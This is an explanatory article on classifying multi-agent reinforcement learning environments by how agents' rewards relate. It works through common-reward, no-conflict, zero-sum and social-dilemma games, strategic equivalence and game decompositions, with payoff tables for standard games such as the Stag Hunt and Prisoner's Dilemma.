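# Classifying multi-agent learning environments by how the agents' rewards relate

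## The four classes and the terms they rest on

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment, usually a game or a simulated world. Each agent observes at least part of the environment, picks an action, and receives a number as its reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. The other agents are its co-players. Researchers compare learning methods on standard test environments, which they sort by how the agents' rewards relate. Four classes are common. In a common-reward game, all agents always receive the same reward. In a no-conflict game, they all have the same favourite outcomes. In a zero-sum game, their rewards always add up to zero. In a social dilemma, everyone does better if all cooperate than if none do, but an individual agent can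 have an incentive to defect.

Level-based foraging, a widely used test environment, illustrates the idea. A few robots move about a grid that contains apples. Every robot and every apple has a level, and robots standing next to an apple can pick it up if they all choose "collect" and their levels add up to at least the apple's level. If every robot receives +1 whenever any robot picks up an apple, it makes no difference who collects what, and the whole problem is coordination. If only the robots that took part in the pick-up receive a reward, the map, moves and apples stay the same, but the robots compete for the low-level apples while still needing each other for the high-level ones.

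A designer could choose other reward rules. With two robots, one rule gives +1 to a robot that lifts an apple alone, −1 to the other robot, and 0 to both for a joint pick-up, so helping would be pointless. Another rule rewards both robots for every apple, whoever collects it, but gives one robot 1 and the other 3. Their rewards would differ in size but rank all outcomes in the same order.

### Returns, best responses and equilibria

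A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action available to an agent, given what the agent has seen so far. A joint policy, written π, consists of one policy for each agent. An agent's return is the sum of the rewards it receives over an episode (one run of the game from start to finish), usually with later rewards discounted. Because chance affects the return, the theory uses the expected return Gᵢ(π), the average return agent i would receive if all agents followed π. An agent "prefers" one joint policy to another only in the sense that its expected return is higher under it. Most of the subject's difficulty arises because Gᵢ depends on every agent's policy, not just agent i's.

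The payoff table below illustrates the remaining terms. It shows a version of the stag hunt that *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) uses as its running example. Action A is to hunt a stag, which takes two hunters, and action B is to settle for a hare. Each cell gives agent 1's reward, then agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
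|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A best response is a policy that maximizes an agent's expected return while its co-players' policies stay fixed. If the partner plays A, the best response is A, which earns 4 instead of 3. If the partner plays B, the best response is B, which earns 2 instead of 0.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent plays a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The stag hunt has two equilibria without randomness, (A, A) and (B, B). It has a third in which each agent plays A with probability 2/3. Each agent then earns 8/3 on average whichever action it plays, so neither gains by switching.

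A joint policy is Pareto-optimal if no alternative gives some agent more reward without giving another less. Here (A, A) is Pareto-optimal. (B, B) is an equilibrium but is not Pareto-optimal, because (A, A) gives both agents more. Two agents can therefore be stuck at an outcome that is worse for both than another, because neither can gain by changing only its own policy.

### From one-shot tables to grids

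The stag hunt is a normal-form game, or one-shot game. Such a game has a finite set of agents, and each agent i has a finite set of actions and a reward function Rᵢ that maps the joint action a (the actions of all agents) to a number. All agents act at once, each receives Rᵢ(a), and the game ends. Agents can also play the same game repeatedly, with policies that depend on earlier rounds.

Foraging needs a richer model because each move changes where the robots stand and which apples are left. A stochastic game, often called a Markov game, adds a set of states, probabilities for the starting state, and probabilities for the next state s′ given the current state s and the joint action a. Agent i's reward function becomes Rᵢ(s, a, s′). A stochastic game with only one state is a repeated table, and one with only one agent is a Markov decision process, the standard model of ordinary reinforcement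 learning.

In a partially observable stochastic game, each agent receives its own observation, which may be incomplete or noisy, instead of seeing the state itself. It has to choose its actions based on the history of its observations. Examples include a robot that sees only the squares around it and a poker player who cannot see the other players' cards.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) arranges these models along two axes. The first is whether the state is fully or partially observed, and the second is whether there is a single agent, several agents with a shared payoff, or several agents with arbitrary payoffs. Because what the agents can see is separate from how their rewards relate, the same classes apply to payoff tables, stochastic games and partially observable stochastic games. A partially observable stochastic game with a common reward is also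 called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, a term that is very common in the literature. Garrido-Merchán treats the two as the same object. Calling an environment a Dec-POMDP therefore places it in the common-reward class.

### The formal definitions

A game is common-reward if, for every pair of agents i and j and at every step,

Rᵢ(s, a, s′) = Rⱼ(s, a, s′).

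It is zero-sum if at every step the rewards of all the agents add up to nothing:

Σᵢ Rᵢ(s, a, s′) = 0.

In a one-shot game, the same equations hold with Rᵢ(a) in place of Rᵢ(s, a, s′). A general-sum game has no restriction on how the rewards relate. Strictly, the term covers every game, but people mostly use it for games that satisfy neither equation.

A game can be treated as zero-sum if the agents' rewards always add up to the same constant, even if that constant isn't zero. In chess, a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so the two players' scores always add up to 1. Subtracting ½ from each score makes the game zero-sum and leaves the best responses unchanged. A zero-sum game guarantees wholly opposed interests only when there are two agents, because each one's reward is then the negative of the other's. With three agents, two can both gain while the third loses and the total stays at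 zero. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that almost all games of pure conflict have two players, because a third player typically gives some pair a chance to cooperate.

For no-conflict games the condition concerns returns over whole joint policies. Christianos and colleagues write it as

arg max Gᵢ(π) = arg max Gⱼ(π) for all agents i and j,

where "arg max" stands for the set of joint policies that make the expected return as large as possible. One lists every joint policy that gives agent 1 its highest return, does the same for each of the others, and checks that the lists match. In the stag hunt both lists contain (A, A) and nothing else, so the game is no-conflict. Every common-reward game passes too, because all the agents are then maximising the same function.

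The no-conflict condition covers only the top of each agent's ranking. The two stag hunters still disagree about lower-ranked outcomes. If agent 1 plays B and agent 2 plays A, the outcome is agent 1's second choice and agent 2's worst. The name "no-conflict" therefore slightly overstates how much the agents' preferences agree in such a game.

The usual definition of a social dilemma starts from a two-agent table in which one action counts as cooperating and the other as defecting. Four payoffs describe it. R (not to be confused with the reward function Rᵢ) is what each agent gets when both cooperate, and P is what each gets when both defect. When only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S, the "sucker" payoff, and the defector gets T, the "temptation". Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the game a social dilemma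 when all of the following hold:

- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited;
- either T > R ("greed") or P > S ("fear"), or both.

The condition 2R > T + S is the least obvious of these. Take R = 3, S = 0 and T = 7. Two agents who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 a round, which is more than steady cooperation pays, and it would be odd to treat steady cooperation as the thing worth achieving. The requirement of greed or fear supplies the temptation, without which there would be no dilemma. Leibo and colleagues give three standard examples, with these payoffs:

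| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection gives an agent a higher reward whatever the other agent does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, even though mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal. In Chicken, an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator but does better to give way to a defector. In the Stag Hunt, an agent gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator, so its only reason to defect is the worry that the other agent will.

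*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, defines greed in the Prisoner's Dilemma as T − R and fear as P − S, and explicitly excludes any psychological meaning. Both equal 1 in the table above. The four values T, R, P and S also assume a symmetric game, in which an agent's payoff depends on the actions and not on who takes them. *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* notes that the classical two-by-two dilemmas are often symmetric. If the agents have different roles or payoffs, one set of four values will not describe both.

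### Four tests of different kinds

Two of these definitions are equations between rewards, one compares the agents' favourite outcomes, and one is about incentives to deviate, so the four do not divide up a single scale.

Tripling one agent's rewards in a common-reward game only changes their units, but the agents' rewards are then no longer equal, so the game is no longer common-reward. The best responses don't change, so the equilibria stay the same. The Pareto-optimal joint policies also stay the same, and the game still counts as no-conflict. Likewise, tripling one player's rewards in a two-player zero-sum game means the rewards no longer sum to zero, but it doesn't change either player's best responses. An environment that narrowly fails one of the equations may therefore pose the same strategic problem as one that satisfies it, although a learning method that assumes a single shared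 reward can't be used on it without modification.

The tests also require different evidence. Reading the reward function is usually enough to tell whether rewards are equal or sum to zero. The no-conflict test requires knowing which joint policies are best for each agent, which in a large environment takes an argument or a lot of computation. The social-dilemma test requires first deciding what counts as cooperating. The actions in a payoff table are already labelled, but no single step on a grid is cooperative in itself. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat cooperation as a property of whole policies and apply the inequalities to the long-run returns those policies produce.

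A game can pass more than one test (the stag hunt is both no-conflict and a social dilemma), and many games pass none.

### Where the classes came from

The idea that games range from shared to opposed interests is usually traced to the economist Thomas Schelling. Early game theory concentrated on zero-sum games. According to the scientific background to Schelling's Nobel Prize (2005), his 1960 book turned attention to the mixture of common and conflicting interests found in almost all decisions that involve several people.

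Schelling (1980), in a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, makes the point by keeping a situation fixed and changing only the payoffs. Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty are on separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is zero-sum. If both win whenever they get off at the same station, it is a game of pure coordination. If both win by meeting but each would rather meet at a different station, they have a bargaining problem. This bargaining game belongs to none of the four classes, because the payoffs don't cancel, the players' favourite outcomes differ, and neither station is naturally "defection".

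Schelling also proposed a diagram that plots each outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on each axis. In pure conflict the points lie on a downward-sloping line, and in pure common interest they lie on an upward-sloping one. He called everything in between a "mixed-motive game", where some pairs of points slope up and others slope down. The stag hunt is a mixed-motive game because moving from (2, 2) to (4, 4) helps both hunters, while moving from (0, 3) to (3, 0) helps one and hurts the other.

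A footnote in the same chapter explains why definitions that use expected returns are stricter than they look. Suppose two agents agree that outcome X is worst, Y is better and Z is best. Agent 1's payoffs for them are 0, 3 and 4, and agent 2's are 0, 1 and 4. If the choice is between Y for certain and an even gamble between X and Z, the gamble has an expected payoff of 2 for both agents. Agent 1 prefers Y, which gives it 3, while agent 2 prefers the gamble because Y gives it only 1. The agents therefore disagree about what to do even though they rank the outcomes identically. For this reason, Schelling required the payoff points of a strictly pure game to lie on a straight line.

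He had to defend the common-interest end of the range because Luce and Raiffa, in the leading textbook of the day, had dismissed it as trivial on the grounds that players who want the same thing can be treated as one person. He answered that they cannot be if they are unable to talk beforehand, since each must then guess what the other expects. I find no better short explanation of why common-reward games are still useful tests, and it applies directly to robots that each see only part of a grid.

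The no-conflict class comes from a 1966 classification by Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer, who sorted the 78 two-by-two games in which neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025), which extends their scheme to all two-by-two games, describes ten categories in the original. One of them, "No Conflict" or "Absolutely Stable", contains the games whose expected outcome gives both players their highest payoff. Researchers in multi-agent learning kept that category and grouped the rest as conflict games. This division does not line up with Schelling's range, so the stag hunt is both no-conflict and mixed-motive.

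Most of the learning literature uses three coarser classes: cooperative, competitive and mixed. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, credit this scheme to Schelling. They define cooperative games by a common reward, competitive games by rewards that sum to zero, and mixed games by individual rewards that give agents motives both to cooperate and to compete. No-conflict games with unequal rewards do not clearly fit any of the three classes, and the mixed class groups social dilemmas with bargaining games and many other games.

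### Words that change meaning between authors

"Cooperative" is the least reliable of the three labels. Christianos and colleagues use it only for common-reward games. Du and colleagues start with the same meaning but add a variant in which the agents have different, possibly private, reward functions and the aim is to raise the average. Under the definitions above, that variant could be almost any general-sum game, because "cooperative" here describes the researcher's objective rather than the agents' rewards. Dafoe and colleagues see opportunities to cooperate in mixed-motive games as well as in common-interest games. In game theory, a "cooperative game" is one in which the players can make binding agreements, whatever their interests.

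"Collaborative" is also used inconsistently. In Schelling's "pure-collaboration" game, all players must rank the outcomes in the same order, whereas Du and colleagues describe their subject as the collaborative side of multi-agent learning and include mixed-motive games.

"Mixed" can mean that interests partly align and partly conflict, which is Schelling's sense. Du and colleagues also equate the mixed setting with general-sum games, whose rewards are unrestricted, and they count contests between two teams as mixed. Such a contest can also be zero-sum. If the teams are the same size and every member of one receives the negative of what every member of the other receives, the rewards add up to zero at each step, although teammates share a common interest.

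## Sorting a two-player game from its payoff table, and where the classes overlap

For a one-shot game between two agents, the payoff table contains everything the four tests need. They can go in this order:

1. Compare the two rewards in each cell. If they are equal in every cell, the game is common-reward.
2. Add up the two rewards in each cell. If every cell has the same total, the game is zero-sum, or becomes so after subtracting half the total from each reward.
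3. Mark the cells where agent 1's reward is highest, then the cells where agent 2's is highest. If the two sets of cells are identical, the game is no-conflict. Otherwise it is a conflict game.
4. If each agent has two actions and the table is symmetric, call one action "cooperate", read off R, S, T and P, and check the dilemma inequalities. Then swap the labels and check again. If either labelling passes, the game is a social dilemma.

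A game can belong to several classes, so all four steps are worth running even after one succeeds. Step 3 compares only cells, whereas the formal definition compares joint policies, which may involve chance. Comparing cells is enough because a random joint policy gives each agent a weighted average of its payoffs in the cells the policy can lead to. That average reaches an agent's maximum only if all of those cells give that agent its maximum payoff.

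Here are six standard games. Each agent has a first and a second action, and each cell gives agent 1's reward, then agent 2's. The Stag Hunt, Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken have the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use, with "cooperate" as the first action.

| Game | Both first | Agent 1 first, agent 2 second | Agent 1 second, agent 2 first | Both second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
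| Matching Pennies | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

In Matching Pennies, each agent shows heads or tails. Agent 1 wins if the coins match and agent 2 wins if they differ. In Battle of the Sexes, two agents want to meet but prefer different venues. The four steps give these results:

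| Game | Equal rewards | Constant sum | Same favourites | Dilemma inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | yes | no | yes | yes (fear only) |
| Matching Pennies | no | yes | no | do not apply |
| Stag Hunt | no | no | yes | yes (fear only) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | no | no | no | yes (greed and fear) |
| Chicken | no | no | no | yes (greed only) |
| Battle of the Sexes | no | no | no | no |

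Step 4 does not apply to Matching Pennies because one agent wants a match and the other wants a mismatch, so no single set of R, S, T and P describes both agents' payoffs.

Battle of the Sexes, which also looks asymmetric, becomes symmetric if each agent's actions are renamed "insist" (on its own favourite venue) and "give way". If both insist or both give way, they miss each other and get 0. If only one gives way, it gets 1 and the other gets 2. With "give way" as cooperation, R = 0, S = 1, T = 2 and P = 0, so mutual cooperation is no better than mutual defection and the first inequality fails. Treating "insist" as cooperation instead doesn't help, because R and P are equal.

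### Which classes can overlap

Every common-reward game is no-conflict, and the Stag Hunt shows that the reverse is false.

A game can be both zero-sum and no-conflict only if each agent's reward is the same in every cell. Suppose a zero-sum game has a cell that gives every agent its highest reward. No agent can get more in any other cell, and the rewards there must still add up to zero, so no agent can get less either. The argument holds for any number of agents and any constant total.

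A zero-sum game also cannot be a social dilemma, because its rewards add up to zero in every outcome. In a social dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so their rewards must add up to more under mutual cooperation.

A symmetric two-by-two social dilemma is also a no-conflict game exactly when T < R, in which case fear is the only reason to defect. The social dilemma inequalities make R larger than both P and S, so only T can equal or exceed R. If T < R, mutual cooperation is the unique favourite of both agents. If T > R, each agent most prefers to defect while the other cooperates, so their favourites differ. Their favourites also differ if T = R, because each agent has two favourite outcomes, only one of which they share.

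The coordination game in the table qualifies as a social dilemma even though its agents always receive the same reward. With the first action as cooperation, R = 2, P = 1 and S = T = 0. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, being "exploited", and the average of exploiting and being exploited. There is no greed because T < R, but P > S counts as fear. Any common-reward game with two actions per agent qualifies if both ways of matching pay more than a mismatch and one match pays more than the other.

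This seems to me a defect in the inequalities as a definition, though harmless if authors report greed and fear separately. An agent in the coordination game who expects its partner to pick the second action should pick it too, and doing so helps both of them. Neither agent is tempted to gain at the other's expense. Testing whether agents resist temptation requires games with T > R, so results on "social dilemmas" that come only from games with T < R are not evidence either way.

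Battle of the Sexes fits none of the four classes, for much the same reason as Schelling's bargaining version of the Holmes and Moriarty story. The discussion of success in bargaining games covers how learning agents settle on a venue.

### Counting the 78 games

Rapoport and Guyer's 1966 list lets us count the games that the four classes leave out. They replaced each agent's payoffs with ranks from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) and allowed no ties. An agent can rank four cells in 24 ways, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible tables. Many of these tables represent the same game, because swapping the rows, the columns or the two agents only relabels it. Most games appear in eight versions, but symmetric games appear in only four, since swapping the agents produces no new tables. The list therefore has 78 games, of which 12 are symmetric and account for 48 tables, and the other 66 account for 528.

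The two agents' 4s fall in the same cell in 144 of the 576 tables. Removing duplicates reduces these to 21 distinct no-conflict games. The other 57 distinct games are conflict games.

The other classes are much smaller than the no-conflict class, which has 21 of the 78 games. In three games, the agents rank all four cells identically, and only these can be common-reward. In three others, the rankings are exactly opposed, and only these can be zero-sum. Five of the 12 symmetric games can satisfy the dilemma inequalities: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and three games with T < R, including the Stag Hunt. The common-reward candidates and the three games with T < R are also no-conflict games. Adding the three zero-sum candidates, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken to the 21 no-conflict games gives 26 games that can belong to at least one class.

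The other 52 games, two thirds of the list, belong to none of the four classes. Some of them would count as social dilemmas under a definition that covered asymmetric games. The count also gives each of the 78 games equal weight, so it doesn't measure how often researchers build each kind. Still, it shows that the four classes are far from covering all games, even among the smallest.

Ranks are not always enough to decide membership, because the inequality 2R > T + S depends on the actual payoffs. Using the ranks in Chicken as payoffs gives T = 4, R = 3 and S = 2, so both sides equal 6 and the test fails. With the payoffs used above, the test passes because 2R = 6 and T + S = 5.

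Listing every possible game is also impractical for larger tables. Williams counted nearly two billion strictly ranked two-player games in which each player has three actions. The first three steps of the procedure still work for a table of any size.

### Other ways to sort the same games

Most two-by-two games contain ties, which the original list excludes. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* extends Rapoport and Guyer's scheme to all 726 ranked games, 648 of which have at least one tie. The paper examines what outcome to expect from the payoffs and whether a dissatisfied player could act to change it.

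A series of rules determines the expected outcome. Players choose a dominant action if they have one, meaning an action that is at least as good as the alternative whatever the other player does and better in at least one case. If only one player has such an action, the other player responds to it. If neither does and the table has a single Pareto-optimal cell, that cell is the expected outcome. Otherwise, each player picks the action with the better worst case or, if the worst cases tie, the one with the better best case. Some games have no expected outcome under these rules.

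The resulting eleven categories are grouped into five broader ones. Under these rules, the coordination game and the Stag Hunt above are both "absolutely stable", because one cell gives both agents their highest payoff. The Prisoner's Dilemma is in a separate group with a few closely related games. Chicken and Battle of the Sexes are both "non-stable", since each has two equilibria and the rules select neither. Matching Pennies has no expected outcome. The four-class scheme instead puts Chicken with the Prisoner's Dilemma and leaves out Battle of the Sexes.

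The two schemes also define "no conflict" differently when there are ties. Suppose a coordination game pays both agents 1 for either way of matching and 0 for a mismatch. Both agents have the same two favourite cells, so the game passes step 3. It fails the 2025 scheme's test, which requires exactly one cell that gives both players their maximum. Under that scheme the game has no expected outcome, which puts it in the same category as Matching Pennies. This grouping makes some sense because in both games the payoffs alone give neither agent a reason to prefer one action to the other.

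The disagreement can also go the other way:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 4, 4 | 3, 4 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Here (A, A) is the only cell that gives both agents their maximum, so the game is absolutely stable under the 2025 scheme. But agent 2 also gets its maximum at (A, B), so the agents' sets of favourites differ and the game is a conflict game under step 3. Anyone who sorts tables with ties should therefore state which rule they used.

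The same authors add a second sorting that depends on how similar a player expects the other to be. Suppose a player believes that the other will choose the same action with probability p. Cooperating then earns pR + (1 − p)S on average, and defecting earns pP + (1 − p)T. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is better if

p > (T − S) / (T − S + R − P),

which is 2/3 for the payoffs above. The same formula applies to a Stag Hunt with payoffs R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, where the threshold is 1/2. Raising R to 100 lowers it to 0.02, while lowering S to −100 instead raises it to 0.98. The ranks are the same in all three versions, and so is the no-conflict label, but the case for cooperating goes from overwhelming to very weak. Combining the two sortings gives 14 types of game.

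The 2025 scheme suits researchers who want to predict what players will do in a small game, while the four classes suit those deciding what a learning method can assume about rewards.

### Rescaling one agent's rewards

Changing the units of one agent's rewards can break the common-reward or zero-sum equation without changing any best response. In the coordination game, multiplying agent 2's rewards by 10 makes the payoffs for the two ways of matching (2, 20) and (1, 10), but the equilibrium in random policies stays the same. Each agent still plays the first action with probability 1/3, which makes agent 1 indifferent because 2 × 1/3 = 1 × 2/3, and agent 2 indifferent because 20 × 1/3 = 10 × 2/3. In Matching Pennies, the same change makes the rewards sum to −9 or 9 instead of zero, but the only equilibrium is still for both agents to show heads half the time.

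One way to catch such cases is to plot the table on Schelling's diagram, which has one agent's payoff on each axis. A two-agent game is a common-reward game in different units if all its cells lie on one upward-sloping straight line, and a zero-sum game in different units if they all lie on one that slopes downward. The rescaled coordination game has points at (0, 0), (1, 10) and (2, 20), which lie on an upward-sloping line. Battle of the Sexes has points at (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), which do not lie on a single line.

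Rescaling an agent's rewards never changes the result of step 3 or how each agent should play, but it does change social welfare, the sum of all agents' returns. In Battle of the Sexes, both meeting places have a total reward of 3. After multiplying agent 2's rewards by 10, agent 1's favourite has a total of 12 and agent 2's has a total of 21, so a researcher who scores agents by total reward would now prefer agent 2's favourite.

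### Payments an agent cannot influence

A less obvious change also preserves best responses. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its co-player 3. Now subtract 4 from each agent's payoff whenever the other cooperates, or subtract 2 instead:

| Outcome | Original | Subtract 4 | Subtract 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | −2, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Only agent 1 cooperates | −1, 3 | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
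| Only agent 2 cooperates | 3, −1 | −1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In a one-shot game, an agent's action cannot change what its co-player does, so the deduction is the same for both of the agent's options, and defecting is still better by exactly 1 in every column. Yet the middle version is a common-reward game whose best outcome is mutual defection, and the version on the right is zero-sum. The usual model of a social dilemma therefore has the same incentives as one game of pure common interest and another of pure conflict.

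Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2016), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, call two games strategically equivalent if they differ only by payments of this kind. They also give quick tests for equivalence. In a two-by-two table, the tests use the sum of an agent's rewards for "both first" and "both second", minus the sum of its rewards for the two mixed cells. This number, which can be called the agent's cross difference, measures how much its gain from switching actions depends on what the other agent does. The game is strategically equivalent to a common-reward game if the two agents' cross differences are equal, and to a zero-sum game if they add up to zero.

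| Game | Agent 1's cross difference | Agent 2's cross difference | Strategically equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | 3 | 3 | common-reward |
| Matching Pennies | 4 | −4 | zero-sum |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 2 | common-reward |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 0 | both |
| Chicken | −2 | −2 | common-reward |
| Battle of the Sexes | 3 | 3 | common-reward |

We can check the result for Battle of the Sexes by subtracting 1 from an agent's reward whenever its co-player goes to that agent's favourite venue. Both agents then get 1 if they meet at either venue, 0 if each goes to its own favourite, and −1 if each goes to the other's favourite. Their rewards are now equal in every cell, so the table no longer shows their disagreement about where to meet, even though the incentives haven't changed.

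Some Prisoner's Dilemmas are equivalent to a common-reward game but not to a zero-sum game. A symmetric game is equivalent to a zero-sum game only if R + P = T + S, which holds for the payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 0 used above. With R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0, the cross differences are both −1, so the game is equivalent only to a common-reward game. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that a two-player game equivalent to both kinds typically has a strictly dominant action for each player. This is because each agent's reward is the sum of a part that depends only on its own action and a part that depends only on the other's, so its best action is the same whatever the other does.

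This notion of equivalence does not include rescaling. Multiplying agent 2's rewards by 10 in the coordination game gives cross differences of 3 and 30, so the game fails both tests even though no best response has changed. If rescaling is also allowed and neither cross difference is zero, multiplying one agent's rewards by a suitable positive number makes the two cross differences either equal or opposite. Almost every two-by-two game therefore has the same best responses as a common-reward game or a zero-sum game. In larger tables, the rescaled cross differences have to be equal for every pair of actions, or opposite for every pair, and many games fail this condition.

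The equivalence is also useful when designing competitive environments. In one of Hwang and Rey-Bellet's examples, agents compete for a prize and each loses reward for its own effort. The total reward falls as effort rises, so the game fails step 2. With two agents, adding each agent's effort penalty to the other's reward makes the total constant again without changing either agent's incentives. So if a designer adds a small movement or energy penalty to a zero-sum game, the rewards no longer sum to zero, but the game is still strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game.

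With three or more agents, a constant total is even less informative about how the agents' interests relate. Suppose agents 1 and 2 receive the same reward, which depends only on their own actions. Subtracting their combined reward from agent 3's makes the game zero-sum, but agent 3 has no reason to act differently because it cannot affect the amount subtracted. Agents 1 and 2 still have a purely common interest.

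### What best responses leave out

The four classes record how one agent's choice affects another agent's reward. In the donation dilemma, that effect is the reason to want cooperation. The classes would be a poor way to sort games by incentives alone, because they separate games that agents should play in the same way.

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) make this separation precise in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*. They draw each joint action as a point and connect two points if only one agent's action differs between them. An arrow on each connection shows which way that agent would rather move, and a number shows how much it would gain. In the donation dilemma, all the arrows lead towards mutual defection. In Matching Pennies, they go round in a circle because at every point one of the agents wants to switch.

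Any game with finitely many players and actions then splits uniquely into three parts:

- A potential part, whose arrows are all consistent with a single score that rises whenever an agent improves its own reward. Games that consist of this part, with or without a non-strategic part, are called potential games. They are exactly the games that are strategically equivalent to a common-reward game.
- A harmonic part, whose arrows run in cycles.
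- A non-strategic part, which depends for each agent only on what the others do.

The non-strategic part of the donation dilemma is each agent's payoff averaged over its own two actions. This average is 2.5 if the co-player cooperates (the mean of 2 and 3) and −0.5 if the co-player defects (the mean of −1 and 0). Subtracting it from the payoffs leaves −0.5 for cooperating and +0.5 for defecting, whatever the co-player does. This remainder is entirely potential, and the harmonic part is zero. The benefit of 3 that an agent gets from a cooperative co-player is the difference between 2.5 and −0.5, so it lies wholly in the non-strategic part, which doesn't affect best responses.

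Candogan and colleagues prove that the non-strategic part never affects a game's equilibria but can change whether they are efficient. For any game, changing this part alone can make the equilibria in which no agent randomizes exactly the Pareto-optimal outcomes. Subtracting 4 in the donation dilemma does this, since mutual defection stays the equilibrium and becomes the best outcome for both agents. A method that finds equilibria would do equally well on both versions, but a researcher who cares about welfare would call its result a failure in the original game and a success in the altered one.

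A zero-sum game need not be harmonic. The version of the dilemma on the right of the table is zero-sum and has no harmonic part, and Candogan and colleagues give the same game, with its actions reordered, as an example of a zero-sum potential game. Rock-paper-scissors is purely harmonic if every win is worth the same amount. If the stakes are 3 for rock against paper, 3 for rock against scissors and 6 for paper against scissors, the game is still zero-sum, but its harmonic part is ordinary rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 4, the average of the three. The rest of the game consists of a potential part and a non-strategic part.

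The decomposition can also be used to measure how close a game is to a class, instead of only whether it belongs. Candogan and colleagues measure a game's distance from the nearest potential game and show that, if the distance is small, the equilibria of that potential game are approximate equilibria of the original. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the same decomposition to build a score for studying when play converges as players repeatedly adjust their strategies. The score does not depend on the non-strategic part and is zero exactly when a game is harmonic.

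### Splitting a game into common and opposed halves

Someone who does care about the effect of one agent on another needs a split that keeps the actual payoffs. Kalai and Kalai, in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, use one known as the coco decomposition, short for "cooperative-competitive". For each cell, the common-reward half gives both agents the average of their two rewards. The zero-sum half gives each agent its difference from that average. In the donation dilemma this produces:

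| Outcome | Original | Common-reward half | Zero-sum half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Only agent 1 cooperates | −1, 3 | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| Only agent 2 cooperates | 3, −1 | 1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the common-reward half, an agent gains 1 by cooperating, whatever the other does. In the zero-sum half, it gains 2 by defecting. Overall, it gains 1 by defecting, which is what it gives up by cooperating in the original game. Mutual cooperation is the best outcome in the common-reward half, whereas subtracting 4 gave a common-reward game whose best outcome was mutual defection. The two differ because the coco split keeps the benefit each agent gives the other, while we can remove it under strategic equivalence.

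The split thus measures how strongly shared interest and rivalry each pull on an agent's choice. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the two pulls add up to greed (T − R) when the co-player cooperates and to fear (P − S) when it defects. Each number in the table below is what an agent gains by switching from cooperation to defection, so a negative number is a pull towards cooperation.

| Game | Common half, co-player cooperates | Common half, co-player defects | Zero-sum half | Greed | Fear |
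|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | −2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | −0.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 |

Splitting the payoffs into a shared-interest half and a zero-sum half separates two games that the dilemma inequalities treat alike. The coordination game and the Stag Hunt both have a fear of 1. In the Stag Hunt, this fear comes from rivalry. If the co-player defects, the shared-interest half favours cooperating by 0.5, but the zero-sum half favours defecting by 1.5. In the coordination game, the zero-sum half is zero everywhere, so all of the "fear" comes from a shared interest in matching.

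The inequality 2R > T + S holds exactly when the table's first column is negative, meaning that one agent's defection from mutual cooperation lowers the average reward.

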